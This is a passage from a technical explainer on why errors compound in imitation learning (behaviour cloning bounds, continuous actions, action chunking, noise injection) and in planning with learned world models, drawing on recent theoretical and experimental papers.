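Networks usually output probabilities, and training seldom fits every action exactly. Foster and colleagues extended the result to such policies by analysing log-loss, −log π(a | s), which engineers already use. Its sum over a demonstration is minus the logarithm of the product of the step probabilities, which is the probability that the policy would choose the entire recorded sequence of actions. Minimising the sum therefore fits whole runs, even though the loss is computed one step at a time. For a deterministic expert,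 the shortfall is at most 8R ln(2|Π|/δ)/N with probability at least 1 − δ.

The horizon H drops out only if Π contains the expert's policy and neither R nor log |Π| grows with H. If either does grow, the shortfall for a given number of demonstrations grows with H as follows.

| | One rule for all steps | A separate rule for each step |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed total reward | No growth | In proportion to H |
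| Reward at every step | In proportion to H | In proportion to H² |

Rajaraman and colleagues studied the case in the bottom right corner, so the two results agree. The result from Foster and colleagues is also consistent with Ross and Bagnell's, because Ross and Bagnell bound how much a given ε can reduce performance, while Foster and colleagues bound the chance of any mistake in a run. Earlier analyses of cloning first showed that ε was at most about ln|Π|/N, then multiplied by H to allow for mistakes spread over as many runs as possible. But if ε is that large in the simple version above, the mistakes must cluster in a few runs, so multiplying by H overstates the number of runs that fail.

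The choice of loss matters less than these conditions. The simple version above counts wrong actions instead of using log-loss, and it reaches the same rate. Foster and colleagues stress that counting errors loses this guarantee when the fit is imperfect. If training leaves an average error of ε' per step, the shortfall can reach RHε', whereas an excess log-loss of ε' adds only order Rε'. But they measure the excess log-loss over a whole demonstration, so if the excess were a fixed amount per step, its total would grow with H too.

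Learning is slower when the expert sometimes chooses at random. The shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/√N instead of 1/N, though for a fixed total reward it still doesn't depend on H. Querying the expert doesn't improve the worst case here either, but Foster and colleagues construct tasks where it helps for other reasons. In one, the expert's first move follows a complicated random pattern that a cloned policy has to reproduce. A learner that can query the expert can instead play any first move and then learn a simple correction.

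Their experiments mostly fit the theory. In each one, an expert network produced demonstrations, and a second network with the same architecture started from new random weights and learned from them. They scaled the rewards so that the expert's average score stayed the same at every horizon. The horizons ranged from 50 to 500 steps on Walker2d, in which a simulated figure learns to walk, and on the Atari game BeamRider. The shortfall on Walker2d hardly changed with the horizon. On BeamRider it shrank, possibly because longer demonstrations contain more data.

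In two other tasks the shortfall did grow with H, slightly in a simple driving game and clearly in a task of closing brackets in the right order. Foster and colleagues explain this by the third condition, since longer strings of brackets need a more complicated policy. They support this with an indirect measure of complexity, based on the size of the expert network's weights, which grew with H and grew much more for the brackets than for the driving game. Training with squared error instead of log-loss made little difference on Walker2d or the driving game.

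The researchers gave both networks the same architecture, which ensured that a matching policy existed. An engineer who clones a human driver can't be sure that one does. Walker2d also has continuous actions, for which the good result doesn't guarantee success. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026) notes that log-loss can't in general guarantee successful copying when the actions are continuous and both the expert and the environment are deterministic.

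### When no policy in the class matches the expert

A learner often can't reproduce what the expert does, however many demonstrations it gets. Theorists call this misspecification. Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification*, give the example of a human driver who understands hand gestures at an intersection that the car's system can't. Differences between bodies have a similar effect. For example, a person can feel a peg slide into a hole, but a robot arm with no sense of touch can't.

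Some error then remains even with unlimited data, and the horizon matters again. Bagnell describes a linear model that learned to steer in a video game from a person's driving. Its error on new recordings was close to its training error, so it wasn't overfitting, but it kept leaving the road even after training on a very large data set. He attributes this to cascading errors. Misspecification may have caused those errors, since no linear rule is likely to reproduce a person's steering exactly.

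Minimizing log-loss can select a poor policy in this situation. Suppose the class contains just two policies for a 100-step task. Policy A reproduces 99% of the expert's runs perfectly, but in the other 1% it gives each of the expert's actions a probability of only 1%. Policy B is certain and correct at 95 steps of every run, but at the other five it gives the expert's action a probability of 45% and a wrong action 55%. The average log-loss per run is 0.01 × 100 × ln 100 = 4.6 for A and 5 × ln(1/0.45) = 4.0 for B. Training therefore selects B, and more data wouldn't change the choice, even though B completes fewer than 2% of runs without a mistake and A would complete 99%.

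Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, measure the distance between a policy's runs and the expert's, and compare the policy that training selects with the closest one in the class. With log-loss, the selected policy's squared distance can be larger than the best possible by a factor proportional to H, and in extreme cases the factor has no limit. Changes to the training method can remove the extreme cases, but any method that adds up a separate loss for each step still has a factor of order H in the worst case. The proof of this worst case relies on a task where the best policy is only a tiny distance from the expert, so per-step losses may do better when the mismatch is larger.

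In principle, the demonstrations contain enough information to avoid the problem. Rohatgi and colleagues describe a method that compares policies on whole runs and keeps the factor constant, but the computation is impractical. They also proved, under a standard assumption from cryptography, that no efficient algorithm can entirely remove the growth with H for a simple family of language models.

In *To Distill or Decide?*, Song, Rohatgi and colleagues (2025) studied a deliberate mismatch, in which engineers train an expert in a simulator that gives it the exact state, then train a second policy to copy it from camera images alone. If the copy infers the state as well as the images allow, it loses at most twice the sum, over all steps, of the probability that the best guess at the state is wrong. This limit grows with the number of steps, H, even though the total reward is fixed. In simulated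 walking tasks, copying became less competitive with ordinary reinforcement learning, which learns by trial and error, as the researchers added noise to the motors.

Espinosa-Dice and colleagues argue that a learner in this position has to act in the world, because it will make some mistakes whatever it does and needs to find out which ones are serious. This is compatible with the result that demonstrations alone contain enough information, because Rohatgi and colleagues judge a policy by how closely its runs resemble the expert's. If a robot's feet are too wide for the ledge, every policy available to it is far from the expert's and their guarantee is of no use. The robot might still reach the end by a longer route that the expert never took, but it can only discover that by trying. *Understanding Off- vs On-Policy Distillation* (2026) mentions a newer result by Viano and colleagues, in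 which efficient imitation doesn't require a policy that matches the expert's, as long as the learner can represent how much reward each action would lead to if the expert took over afterwards.

The expert may also make mistakes that the learner shouldn't copy. Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, consider an expert whose choice is replaced by noise with probability η at each step, and ask what it takes to match the same expert without the noise. With recorded demonstrations alone, the number needed grows exponentially with the number of steps H, roughly as 1/(1 − η)ᴴ. This is because the chance that a demonstration contains no noise is (1 − η)ᴴ, another case of pⁿ. At 5% noise, only 0.6% of 100-step demonstrations contain none.

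Querying does help when the expert is noisy. The learner can follow its own best guess at the clean policy and ask the expert for advice along the way, so that one bad answer doesn't spoil the rest of the run. Sriraman and colleagues proved that the number of rounds then grows no faster than H² if the learner knows how the noise behaves. They tested the idea on language models learning to add 31 numbers modulo 7 and solve school mathematics problems. Their querying method did about as well as cloning with log-loss when the expert was clean, and much better when it was noisy.

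## Copying an expert when actions are continuous

The bounds for discrete choices depend on the share of steps at which the policy picks the wrong action. When an action is a real number, such as a steering angle, that share is nearly always 100%. A policy that turns the wheel by 10.02 degrees where the expert turned it by 10 counts as wrong, even though it is very close.

*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) gives a small example. The expert's action is an unknown function of one number between 0 and 1, with a slope of at most 1. From n exact samples, a learner can get within about 1/n of the right action. But if every inexact match counts as an error, its expected error rate in the worst case is still 1. With ε = 1, the bound εH² becomes H², which is useless because the total loss over H steps can't exceed H. The log-loss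 guarantee fails for the same reason.

With continuous actions, we need to know how large a deviation is and whether the following steps shrink it or enlarge it.

### How a deviation grows

Let e(t) be the distance between the policy's state and the expert's after t steps. Suppose that each step multiplies an existing deviation by at most L, and that the policy's own error adds at most ε. (Here ε is a distance, not a share of wrong actions.) Then

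e(t + 1) ≤ L·e(t) + ε.

If both runs start from the same state, the deviation after t steps is at most ε(1 + L + L² + … + Lᵗ⁻¹). The table gives this bound for ε = 0.01.

| Steps | L = 0.9 | L = 1 | L = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| 20 | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.57 |
| 50 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 11.6 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 1,378 |

If the distances are in metres, the policy adds at most a centimetre of error at each step. At L = 0.9, old errors fade quickly enough that the total never passes 10 centimetres. At L = 1, errors add up without fading. At L = 1.1, the upper limit after 50 steps is 11.6 metres, although a real arm would hit something long before that. Halving ε halves every number in the table, but at L = 1.1 the deviation takes only about seven more steps to reach the same size as before.

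The factor L depends on the policy as well as the machine, because a closed-loop policy reacts to the deviation. If a gripper drifts to the right of the expert's path, the policy might steer it back or further to the right. Demonstrations that stay on the path don't contain the correct reaction, so a policy can have a tiny ε on the expert's states and still an L above 1.

### Stability

Two runs of the same system may start in slightly different states or take slightly different actions. The system is exponentially stable if the effect of each difference, t steps later, is at most Cρᵗ times the size of that difference, where C is a constant and ρ is below 1. The gap between the runs can widen before it closes, because C can be greater than 1. If only the actions differ, by at most ε at every step, the gap never exceeds Cε/(1 − ρ), however long the runs are.

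A system can be stable in open loop, under any fixed list of actions, or in closed loop, with a particular policy steering it. A marble in a bowl settles at the bottom after a nudge, without anyone correcting it. A broomstick balanced on a palm falls over under any fixed list of hand movements, but a skilled person can keep it upright. Feedback can also make a system unstable, as when a driver overcorrects on a straight road and swerves wider and wider.

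Imitation can fail even when the system is stable both in open loop and under the expert's control. Simchowitz and colleagues proved that, under these conditions, a smooth, deterministic copy of a smooth, deterministic expert can have an error that grows exponentially with the horizon.

### Two systems with identical demonstrations

The core of the proof is a pair of systems, each with its own expert. The state has two numbers, which we can call the sideways position x and the forward position y, and the action has two parts, u and v. With the setting the researchers used in their simulations, the rules are as follows (0.969 is rounded):

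| | System 1 | System 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Next x | 1.125x + 0.1875y + u | −0.969x + 0.1875y + u |
| Next y | −0.1875x + 0.75y + v | 0.75y + v |
| Expert's u | −1.125x − 0.1875y | 0.969x − 0.1875y |
| Expert's v | 0.1875x | 0 |

Both systems settle at zero, whether left alone or controlled by their own experts. If the demonstrations start with x = 0, both experts choose u = −0.1875y and v = 0. In both systems x then stays at zero and y shrinks to 0.75y, so the recordings are identical and the learner can't tell which system it has.

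Suppose the copy has learned these actions, and a small error then moves x away from zero. A smooth policy responds to small deviations roughly in proportion to their size, so it adds a term ax to u, where a is a constant. The next x is (1.125 + a)x in system 1 and (a − 0.969)x in system 2. The deviation shrinks only if a is between −2.125 and −0.125 in system 1, and between −0.031 and 1.969 in system 2. These ranges don't overlap, so any value of a makes the deviation grow in at least one system. The best compromise, a ≈ −0.078, makes it grow by 4.7% per step in both, or about 98-fold over 100 steps.

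System 1 is stable when left alone. Without y, x would grow by 12.5% per step, but a positive x pushes y down, and a negative y pulls x back. The expert's action cancels the effect of y on x, so a policy that copies it faithfully removes this correction. The expert compensates with the −1.125x term in its rule, but that term never appears in the demonstrations because x is always zero. A policy that did nothing would keep both systems stable, but it would be a poor copy of the expert.

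The initial error arises in the half of the runs that start in a separate region. There, the expert's first action is a complicated function of the position and takes the state exactly to zero. The learner can only approximate this function, so its first action leaves the state slightly off zero. The expert's recorded runs stay at zero from then on, so they contain no corrections to learn from.

In the full theorem, some learning method can reduce the error on the expert's states to order εₙ, which shrinks as the number of demonstrations n grows. But for any method that returns a smooth policy with either no randomness or the same noise distribution in every state, the family contains at least one task where running the policy for H steps leads to an extra loss of at least order 1.05ᴴεₙ, up to a ceiling that depends on how smooth the policy is. Since 1.05¹⁰⁰ is about 131, keeping this lower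 bound the same on a task 100 steps longer would require the error on the expert's states to be about 131 times smaller.

The result extends beyond behaviour cloning to reinforcement learning from recorded data, even with a known reward, as long as the learner can't act in the system or question the expert. It depends on the learner not knowing the dynamics, since a learner that knew it had system 1 could choose a suitable *a*.

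Simchowitz and colleagues also trained policies on a four-dimensional version of system 1, using 8,192 demonstrations and rollouts of up to 32 steps. As training continued, ordinary behaviour cloning's error on held-out demonstrations fell, but its rollouts deviated further sideways. Random actions did worse than the learned policies in short rollouts but better in longer ones, because they don't depend on the state and so don't disrupt the system's own stability. Diffusion policies, which produce an action by gradually removing noise from a random starting point, did better than ordinary cloning. Executing their actions in chunks of four or eight helped further.

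### Policies that avoid the exponential growth

The proof depends on the copy reacting to small deviations in one smooth, fixed way. To show what happens without this restriction, Simchowitz and colleagues use a simpler system with one number, x, whose next value is either ρx + u or −ρx + u. The learner knows ρ, which is greater than 1, but not the sign. A smooth deterministic policy again reacts with roughly u = ax, and any a makes the deviation grow in one of the two cases. Several less conventional policies avoid this:

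- A policy that depends on the time step can alternate between u = −ρx and u = ρx. One of these cancels the deviation exactly, so x reaches zero within two steps.
- A policy with a memory can work out the sign from the result of its first action, then cancel the deviation.
- A random policy can toss a coin between the same two actions at every step. Each toss either removes the deviation or multiplies it by 2ρ, so the chance that any deviation remains halves each time.
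- A non-smooth policy can divide the possible sizes of x into bands and switch the sign of its reaction from one band to the next.

The random policy reduces the harm but doesn't remove it, because a few runs still go far off course. With ρ = 1.1, a starting deviation of 0.01 and a maximum cost of 1, the average cost at any step stays below 0.02. For the original family of tasks, the researchers proved a weaker lower bound that still applies to many smooth policies whose randomness varies with the state.

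Randomness also matters when engineers turn continuous actions back into discrete ones. Many robot policies round each part of an action to one of a fixed set of values, so that a network can output it much as a language model outputs a word. These rounding errors can compound. According to *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization*, they reduce performance by at most order H² times the rounding error if the expert's runs are exponentially stable and a small change of state barely changes the policy's action probabilities. Such a policy will probably act the same slightly off the path as on it, and the system's stability then shrinks the deviation. The paper favours evenly spaced bins over a set of actions learned from data, especially for a deterministic expert. It gives an example of a stable system where a learned set has a tiny rounding error on the expert's states but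 performs substantially worse at each step in operation.

Better data can remove the problem even for smooth deterministic policies. If the expert's states spread in every direction around its usual path, the recordings include its corrections. Simchowitz and colleagues proved that the performance gap between ordinary behaviour cloning and the expert then grows only in proportion to H. This requires the expert to stabilise the system, which may be unstable in open loop.

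Without such data, compounding errors can be unavoidable in an unstable system. The researchers constructed tasks, stable only under the expert's control, on which every learner that relies on the expert's recordings alone has an error of at least order 2ᴴεₙ, up to a fixed ceiling. This holds even for policies with memory, randomness or abrupt switches. The number of state dimensions the proof needs grows only with the logarithm of the horizon, and 37 are enough for 50 steps.

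### Chunks in a stable system

Executing several actions without observing the state in between is a simple way to stop a policy from reacting badly to small deviations. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) proved in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* that this can prevent errors from growing exponentially if the system is open-loop stable.

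During a chunk, the actions don't depend on the current deviation, so the system's own stability shrinks it. When the policy observes the state again and chooses a new chunk, its choice may enlarge the deviation. Suppose, as a simplification, that the system shrinks a deviation by 10% per step and each new decision multiplies it by 3. With a chunk of k actions, the net factor is 3 × 0.9ᵏ, which falls below 1 at k = 11. If each decision multiplied the deviation by 9 instead, 21 actions would be enough. The required length therefore grows only with the logarithm of the factor by which each decision multiplies the deviation.

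The theorem treats a chunk as the output of an imagined rollout, in which a policy acts on a model of the system. It assumes that the imagined system is stable under that policy and that similar states lead to similar actions, but the model doesn't have to be accurate. If the chunks are long enough, the total squared deviation from the expert's run, with each step counting for at most 1, is at most a constant times the squared error on the expert's states. The constant doesn't depend on the horizon. The guarantee depends on the number of actions executed, so it doesn't cover predicting 16 actions and executing only the first.

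Zhang and colleagues tested this on a six-dimensional version of system 1, with 100 demonstrations of 64 steps. Policies with chunks of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 actions all fitted the training data almost perfectly. The deviation grew exponentially when the policy chose a new action at every step, and longer chunks reduced the growth.

They also tested chunks on a simulated robot arm, in a precise assembly task called tool_hang. The expert was a trained network without randomness, and the learners received the full state, so chunks could not have helped by making up for missing information or by handling demonstrators who use several strategies. Executing a few more actions before taking a new observation raised success sharply, while the number of actions the network predicted mattered less. Very long chunks lowered success, as we might expect when an arm moves for about a second and a half without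 feedback.

The theorem's requirement of a stable system matters. Executing whole chunks failed badly on HalfCheetah, a simulated running figure without the low-level controllers that steady a robot arm. The experiments also didn't enforce the assumption about the imagined system. The networks just learned to predict several actions, so the theorem supports their results but doesn't fully cover them.

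### Noise on the expert's actions

If the system is unstable in open loop, the learner needs different data. Zhang and colleagues analyse a method in which the machine executes each of the expert's actions with a small random disturbance, while the computer records the action the expert intended. The disturbance pushes the machine slightly off course, so the next recorded action includes the expert's correction.

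In system 1, a disturbance to u would move x away from zero, and the recording would then contain the missing −1.125x. In general, errors in the policy's actions and noise in the expert's actions push the machine in the same directions. Noise causes the largest deviations in the directions where deviations grow most, so the learner gets the most examples where it needs them and doesn't need examples of every possible deviation.

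The guarantee requires the system to be stable under the expert's control, and the dynamics and both policies to be smooth. The noise must also be small enough that its effects are approximately linear. If half of the demonstrations contain noise of size σ and half contain none, the total squared deviation is at most of order H/σ² times the squared error on the demonstrations. This bound grows linearly with H instead of exponentially, and under somewhat stronger conditions the dependence on H fades as the data increase. The lower bound for unstable systems doesn't apply because the learner no longer relies only on demonstrations without noise.

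The half of the demonstrations recorded without noise prevents a different error. Suppose an expert in a system with many dimensions always moves the state to zero in one step. With noise, nearly all the recorded states lie some distance from zero, so a policy could match every recording and still choose the wrong action at zero. One demonstration without noise would expose this error because it reaches zero.

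Zhang and colleagues tested the method on HalfCheetah and on Humanoid, a simulated human figure, in runs of 300 steps. With enough noise on HalfCheetah, it did about as well as DAgger and DART, a method that adjusts its noise to the learner's errors, even though it collected all its data in one round and they used five. On Humanoid it was more reliable than either. Recording the intended action was essential, because training on the disturbed actions led to very poor performance at high noise levels. The proportion of clean demonstrations made little difference once there were enough noisy ones. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that random disturbances may be unsuitable for delicate work. Other ways of collecting data with noise have different drawbacks.

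### How closely real robots resemble these systems

The exponential lower bounds are worst cases over tasks designed to be hard, so they don't predict how a typical robot will behave. Foster and colleagues saw no exponential growth in error in their walking task, although its actions were continuous. The theory also relies on smooth dynamics, but forces change abruptly when a gripper touches a cup.

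Many robot arms are closer to the stable case because the policy outputs a desired hand position and a fast low-level controller moves the joints to reach it. Zhang and colleagues argue that the arm and controller together respond stably to the policy's commands, since small differences in the commanded positions lead to only small differences in the movement. *Behavior Cloning Under PD Control* (2026) analyses how the controller's settings affect the way a cloned policy's errors propagate.

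Goyal (2026), in *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking*, tested for stability directly in 12 simulated manipulation tasks. At many states, he added an error about as large as the trained policy's usual error to one action, then compared the run with an undisturbed one. He called a state stable if the difference between the runs, changing at the fitted rate, would shrink by at least half over the measurement period, and unstable if it would at least double. For either label, the sign of the rate also had to be statistically clear.

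When the arm carried out the remaining actions without new observations, at most 5.5% of states in any set of runs were stable over 24 steps, between 3% and 31% were unstable, and most were neither. Over eight steps, between 40% and 85% were unstable. The deviation typically grew quickly at first and then levelled off, perhaps partly because the arm needs a few steps to carry out a wrong command.

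A deviation that levels off is closest to L = 1 in the recursion, where errors from successive steps add up. It doesn't fit lasting exponential growth, or exponential stability, which allows a deviation to grow at first but then requires it to shrink. Goyal introduced only one error per run, though, so his measurements don't show how repeated errors combine. The rates also varied widely between states of the same task, so a single value of L or ρ describes the whole task poorly.

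When the policy chose a new action at every step, the deviation often stopped clearly growing, but it seldom shrank. Only 3 to 88 states per task were stable under this closed-loop control. These results support the concern that a cloned policy may not learn the expert's corrections. They also mean that the guarantee for chunks can't fully explain why chunks succeed on these tasks. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) is part of a continuing dispute over the explanation.

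## Planning inside a learned model of the world

A planner with a world model predicts the outcome of each candidate action sequence step by step, using each prediction as the next input, and chooses the sequence whose predicted outcome scores best. Errors can build up in these predictions much as they do in a cloned policy's actions. The search also favours sequences for which the model's predictions are too favourable. Experiments published in 2026 suggest that planning for a distant goal can fail even if every prediction is right, because the score may not show which actions lead towards the goal. This failure is easy to mistake for compounding error.

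### How prediction errors grow

The recursion for copied actions, e(t + 1) ≤ L·e(t) + ε, also applies to imagined rollouts. Here e(t) is the distance between the real state and the predicted state after the same t actions, ε is the largest error the model can make in one step from a correct input, and L is the largest factor by which the model can multiply an error already in its input.

Here L depends only on the model, because a candidate plan is a fixed list of actions that doesn't respond to deviations. Better training can't always bring L below 1. If small differences grow in the real world, as they do for a balanced broomstick, an accurate model has to reproduce that growth.

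Song and Cai (2026), in *Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models*, apply the recursion to worlds made of linked items, such as software tools that call one another. Some of their models predict both the state of each item and the links between items, so errors in either prediction cause errors in the other. Suppose each kind of error would shrink by 10% per step on its own, but also adds 20% of its size to the other. If the two start equal, both grow by 10% per step, since 0.9 + 0.2 = 1.1.

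Such limits can be far too pessimistic. Song and Cai estimated growth factors for seven kinds of network with 50 items each. The factor was about 9 per step for a simple chain and 225 for a network that links every item to every other, yet the fully linked network had the lowest median error after 32 steps. Networks with a few highly connected hubs had a factor of only 24, but their rollouts diverged in all three runs.

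The recursion also needs a value for ε, which engineers often measure on recorded actions. A planner tries many actions that no demonstrator would choose, and the model may predict the results of those actions much less accurately. *pico-WAM* (Pandya, 2026) trained a small model on 164 demonstrations of Push-T, a simulated task in which the agent pushes a T-shaped block onto a target. A second version was also trained on short simulator runs with randomly altered actions.

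The two versions predicted held-out demonstrations about equally well. Under random actions, the extra data cut the typical error in the block's position after ten steps from 14.8 pixels to 7.1. When a planner used the models, the block's greatest overlap with the target averaged 44% with the first version and 78% with the second. Testing only on recorded actions would not have revealed this difference. Planning with the second version only matched the average overlap of a cloned policy that did no planning, but it finished the task more often (33% of runs against 23%).

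### How the search finds the model's mistakes

A planner picks the candidate with the lowest predicted cost, which may be low because the plan is good or because the model underestimates its cost. Suppose ten plans are equally good, and the model's errors in predicting their costs are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. The chosen plan's predicted cost will be about 1.5 too low on average. With 300 plans, it will be about 2.9 too low. Each estimate is unbiased, but choosing the lowest one creates a bias that grows with the number of candidates. Researchers call it model exploitation when a search finds behaviour that works well only in the model.

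*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines a model as exploitable if it reverses the true order of at least one pair of policies. The paper proves that when the policies' action probabilities can vary continuously, every model is exploitable unless it rates all policies the same or ranks them all correctly. This rules out a cautious model that sometimes rates two policies as equal when one is better, but never puts the worse one first. The proof looks at small changes to a policy. If some change raises the true reward and lowers the predicted one, the policies before and after it form a reversed pair. If no such change exists anywhere, the model must either rank all policies correctly or rate them all the same.

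A reversed pair may differ by too little to matter, so the paper also works out how far ahead a planner can look without a large reversal. Let δ be the largest difference between the model's and the world's probabilities for the next state, and let each step's reward lie between 0 and 1. Suppose we accept reversals unless the model and the world each put a different policy ahead by more than 1 unit of total reward. If δ is 1%, the safe horizon is 11 steps. If δ is 0.01%, it is 101 steps. Planning about ten times further ahead therefore requires a model with 100 times less error, a square like the one in the imitation bound εH². (The horizon here is an effective one, set by how quickly the planner discounts later rewards.)

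These are worst cases, and a planner may never choose the policies that the model misranks. Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, measured how often a planner does choose them. They tested the cross-entropy method (CEM), a common planner that draws a batch of random action sequences, keeps those with the lowest predicted cost, and draws the next batch near them. After every round of search, they executed the current plan in a simulator.

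In a task called Wall, an agent has to pass through a door to reach a goal in the next room. The plans solved 56% of 148 problems after 11 rounds of search, 39% after 30 and 28% after 60. Over the 30 rounds of the standard search, the predicted value of the quantity the planner minimizes kept falling, while its true value rose after round 11. By round 30, the plans failed on 52% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved.

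Early rounds mostly discard plans that really are bad. Later, the remaining candidates all have low predicted costs, and the differences between those costs increasingly come from the model's errors. On average, 85% of a difference in predicted cost between two candidates carried over to their true costs at round 10, but only 44% did at round 20.

Tian and colleagues traced the errors on Wall to a fault in the training data. The stored positions showed the agent moving half as far as it moved in the images. The model's validation error was normal, so the usual check didn't reveal the problem, but the search found plans that exploited it. Several changes helped:

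| Change on Wall | Success after 30 rounds |
|---|---|
| None | 39% |
| Keep actions within the range of the training data | 52% |
| Penalise disagreement among five models | 61% |
| Check actions against predicted states | 76% |
| Correct the training data | 82% |

The check in the fourth row uses a small extra network to estimate, from two consecutive predicted states, the sum of the five actions between them. The planner penalises a candidate whose actions don't add up to that sum. Tian and colleagues compared actions with predictions because the predictions alone barely distinguished failed plans from successful ones. The predicted cost was about equally low for both, and nearly all the failed plans ended in a realistic predicted state.

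Wall was an unusually bad case. When a simulated arm had to move a cube, success fell only from 68% to 64% during the search. Across 13 combinations of model, task and planner, seven lost between 14% and 68% of the problems they had solved, and six lost at most 8%. The extra check did not significantly improve results for those six.

The type of search matters too. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) describes planners that use gradient descent to adjust every action in a sequence in the direction that lowers the predicted cost. This drove the model into states unlike its training data and widened the gap between predicted and simulated distance to the goal, whereas CEM tended to reduce both distances. The results on Wall show that CEM can have this problem too.

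A model can also rank plans in the wrong order if the world changes after training. In examples from *JEPA-TTT* (2026), a model that was not updated after the dynamics changed predicted a higher reward for the worse of two plans. Updating the model's predictor during operation restored the correct order.

### Older remedies for unreliable predictions

A model trained one step at a time receives only correct inputs during training. In 2014, Erik Talvitie proposed training it on its own predictions as well, with the recorded next state as the target. Arun Venkatraman, Martial Hebert and Drew Bagnell developed a similar method in 2015. They rolled the model out along a recorded run, paired each predicted state with the true state one step later, added these pairs to the training data, and retrained the model.

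If a prediction puts a robot five centimetres too far left, this training teaches the model to predict a return to the recorded path at the next step, which lowers L in the recursion. But a real robot five centimetres to the left would probably stay there, so the corrections may be less suitable for action sequences far from the recordings. Many newer methods instead roll the model forward for several steps during training and minimise the error over all of them.

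In 2018, Kurtland Chua and colleagues introduced PETS, which plans with an ensemble of networks, each trained on a different random sample of the data. The networks' predictions tend to be similar where data are plentiful and differ where data are scarce. PETS simulates each candidate plan many times with different networks and averages the predicted rewards, so a plan with a high predicted reward from only one network gets a mediocre score. Later methods subtract a penalty when the predictions differ. Comparing the networks can't reveal an error they all share, which may be why the ensemble recovered only part of the lost success on Wall.

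MBPO, which Michael Janner and colleagues published in 2019, uses the model to train a policy. It starts short imagined rollouts from states the agent visited in past real runs. A rollout of a few steps can begin anywhere in a 1,000-step task, and errors compound only over those few steps. On some tasks, Janner and colleagues used single-step rollouts. Short rollouts don't show the later consequences of an action, so MBPO also needs a learned estimate of future reward.

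MPC limits compounding error by replanning from a fresh measurement, which resets the error in the starting state to nearly zero. However, each new plan still relies on an imagined rollout, and each new search can still exploit the model's errors. On the cube task, replanning raised CEM's success rate from 64% to 70%. On Wall, success reached 88% with the second plan, helped by a rule that stopped each search after 10 rounds, before the plans began to get worse.

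### Goals beyond the end of the rollout

These remedies all address faulty predictions. In *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models*, Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar (2026) tested what else limits a planner. They used Meta-World, a set of simulated tasks in which a robot arm opens doors, presses buttons and moves objects. An existing visual network, left unchanged, turned the camera images into latent states. They trained a small predictor to forecast the next latent state from recent states and an action. Of the five visual networks they compared, V-JEPA 2.1 gave the most consistent results.

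One test, which involved no control, compared an expert's next five steps from a point in a successful run with 100 random sequences of the same length. The model predicted the states each sequence would lead to, and the sequence's score was the smallest distance between any of those states and a target, which was a state the expert reached later. A target counted as within the "plannable range" if, on average, at most 10% of the random sequences scored lower than the expert's.

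The range was ten steps with V-JEPA 2.1 and between five and ten across all five networks, whereas the expert needed 16 to 53 steps to finish a task. The same test on 2,958 recorded runs of a real robot gave ranges of zero to five steps, although the robot's steps differed in length from the simulator's.

Making the predictor 81 times larger improved its predictions but did not extend its range. Training over five steps instead of one extended the range from five steps to ten, and training over 20 steps did not extend it further. Getting past ten required a longer rollout during planning. For targets 20 steps ahead, about a third of random action sequences scored better than the expert's with a five-step rollout. None did with a 20-step rollout, even though errors had four times as many steps to build up. However, random sequences are easy to beat. When the alternatives were noisy copies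 of the expert's actions, between 2% and 25% scored better than the original, depending on the amount of noise.

Alrasheed and colleagues then let the planner control the arm, with 20 runs on each of 16 tasks. In most runs, the target was an image of the finished task. Without feedback, the planner received one observation at the start and planned every later action from predicted states, for up to 100 steps. With MPC, it received a new observation after every step.

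| Rollout | Target | Without feedback | With MPC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 steps | Finished task | 23% | 30% |
| 30 steps | Finished task | 36% | 52% |
| 5 steps | Expert's state 5 steps ahead | – | 76% |

The results suggest that compounding error was not the main problem. If it had been, feedback should have helped a great deal and longer rollouts should have reduced success. With a five-step rollout, feedback raised success only from 23% to 30%, and lengthening the rollout helped more, even without feedback. The 30-step rollouts in the table used six times as much computation, but MPC still reached 47% when the planner tried fewer candidates to compensate.

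To eliminate prediction error, they replaced the learned model with the simulator, which gives the exact result of every action. The planner still looked only five steps ahead.

| Target | Learned model | Exact simulator |
|---|---|---|
| 5 steps ahead | 76% | 92% |
| 20 steps ahead | 40% | 41% |

Planning with the simulator scored 51 percentage points lower for distant targets than for near ones. Prediction error can't explain any of that drop, because the simulator's predictions are exact. Replacing the learned model with the simulator added 16 points for near targets and about one for distant ones. This comparison is only approximate, because the simulator's planner measured distances between real positions and the learned model's planner measured them between latent states.

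Distance to the goal is a poor way to score plans when the rollout ends long before the goal. Suppose a robot's goal is directly behind the wall in front of it, and the only door is off to one side. The right first steps lead away from the goal, so a planner that looks five steps ahead rejects them and keeps the robot at the wall. Better predictions don't help, and replanning doesn't either, because each new plan uses the same score. Something similar happened when the arm had to close a drawer. With a five-step rollout and a target 20 steps ahead, about three quarters of the random sequences scored better than the expert's.

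Even when the route requires no detour, good and bad candidate plans can end up at nearly the same distance from a faraway target. On one task, the spread of scores relative to their average shrank by a factor of 12 when the target moved from five steps ahead to 20.

Much of the failure people attribute to compounding error may therefore come from scoring distant goals with short rollouts. Both problems get worse as tasks get longer, so a falling success rate doesn't show which one is the cause. An engineer can separate them by changing the rollout length while keeping the task the same, or by planning with a simulator instead of the learned model.

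Prediction errors probably still matter in long rollouts. On eight tasks where both the target and the end of the rollout were 20 steps ahead, planning succeeded in 37% of runs with the learned model and 55% with the simulator, though the two used different distance measures, which may explain part of the gap. Alrasheed and colleagues tested only one family of models, whose visual networks weren't trained on the tasks. A planner that scores states by a learned estimate of future reward might behave differently.

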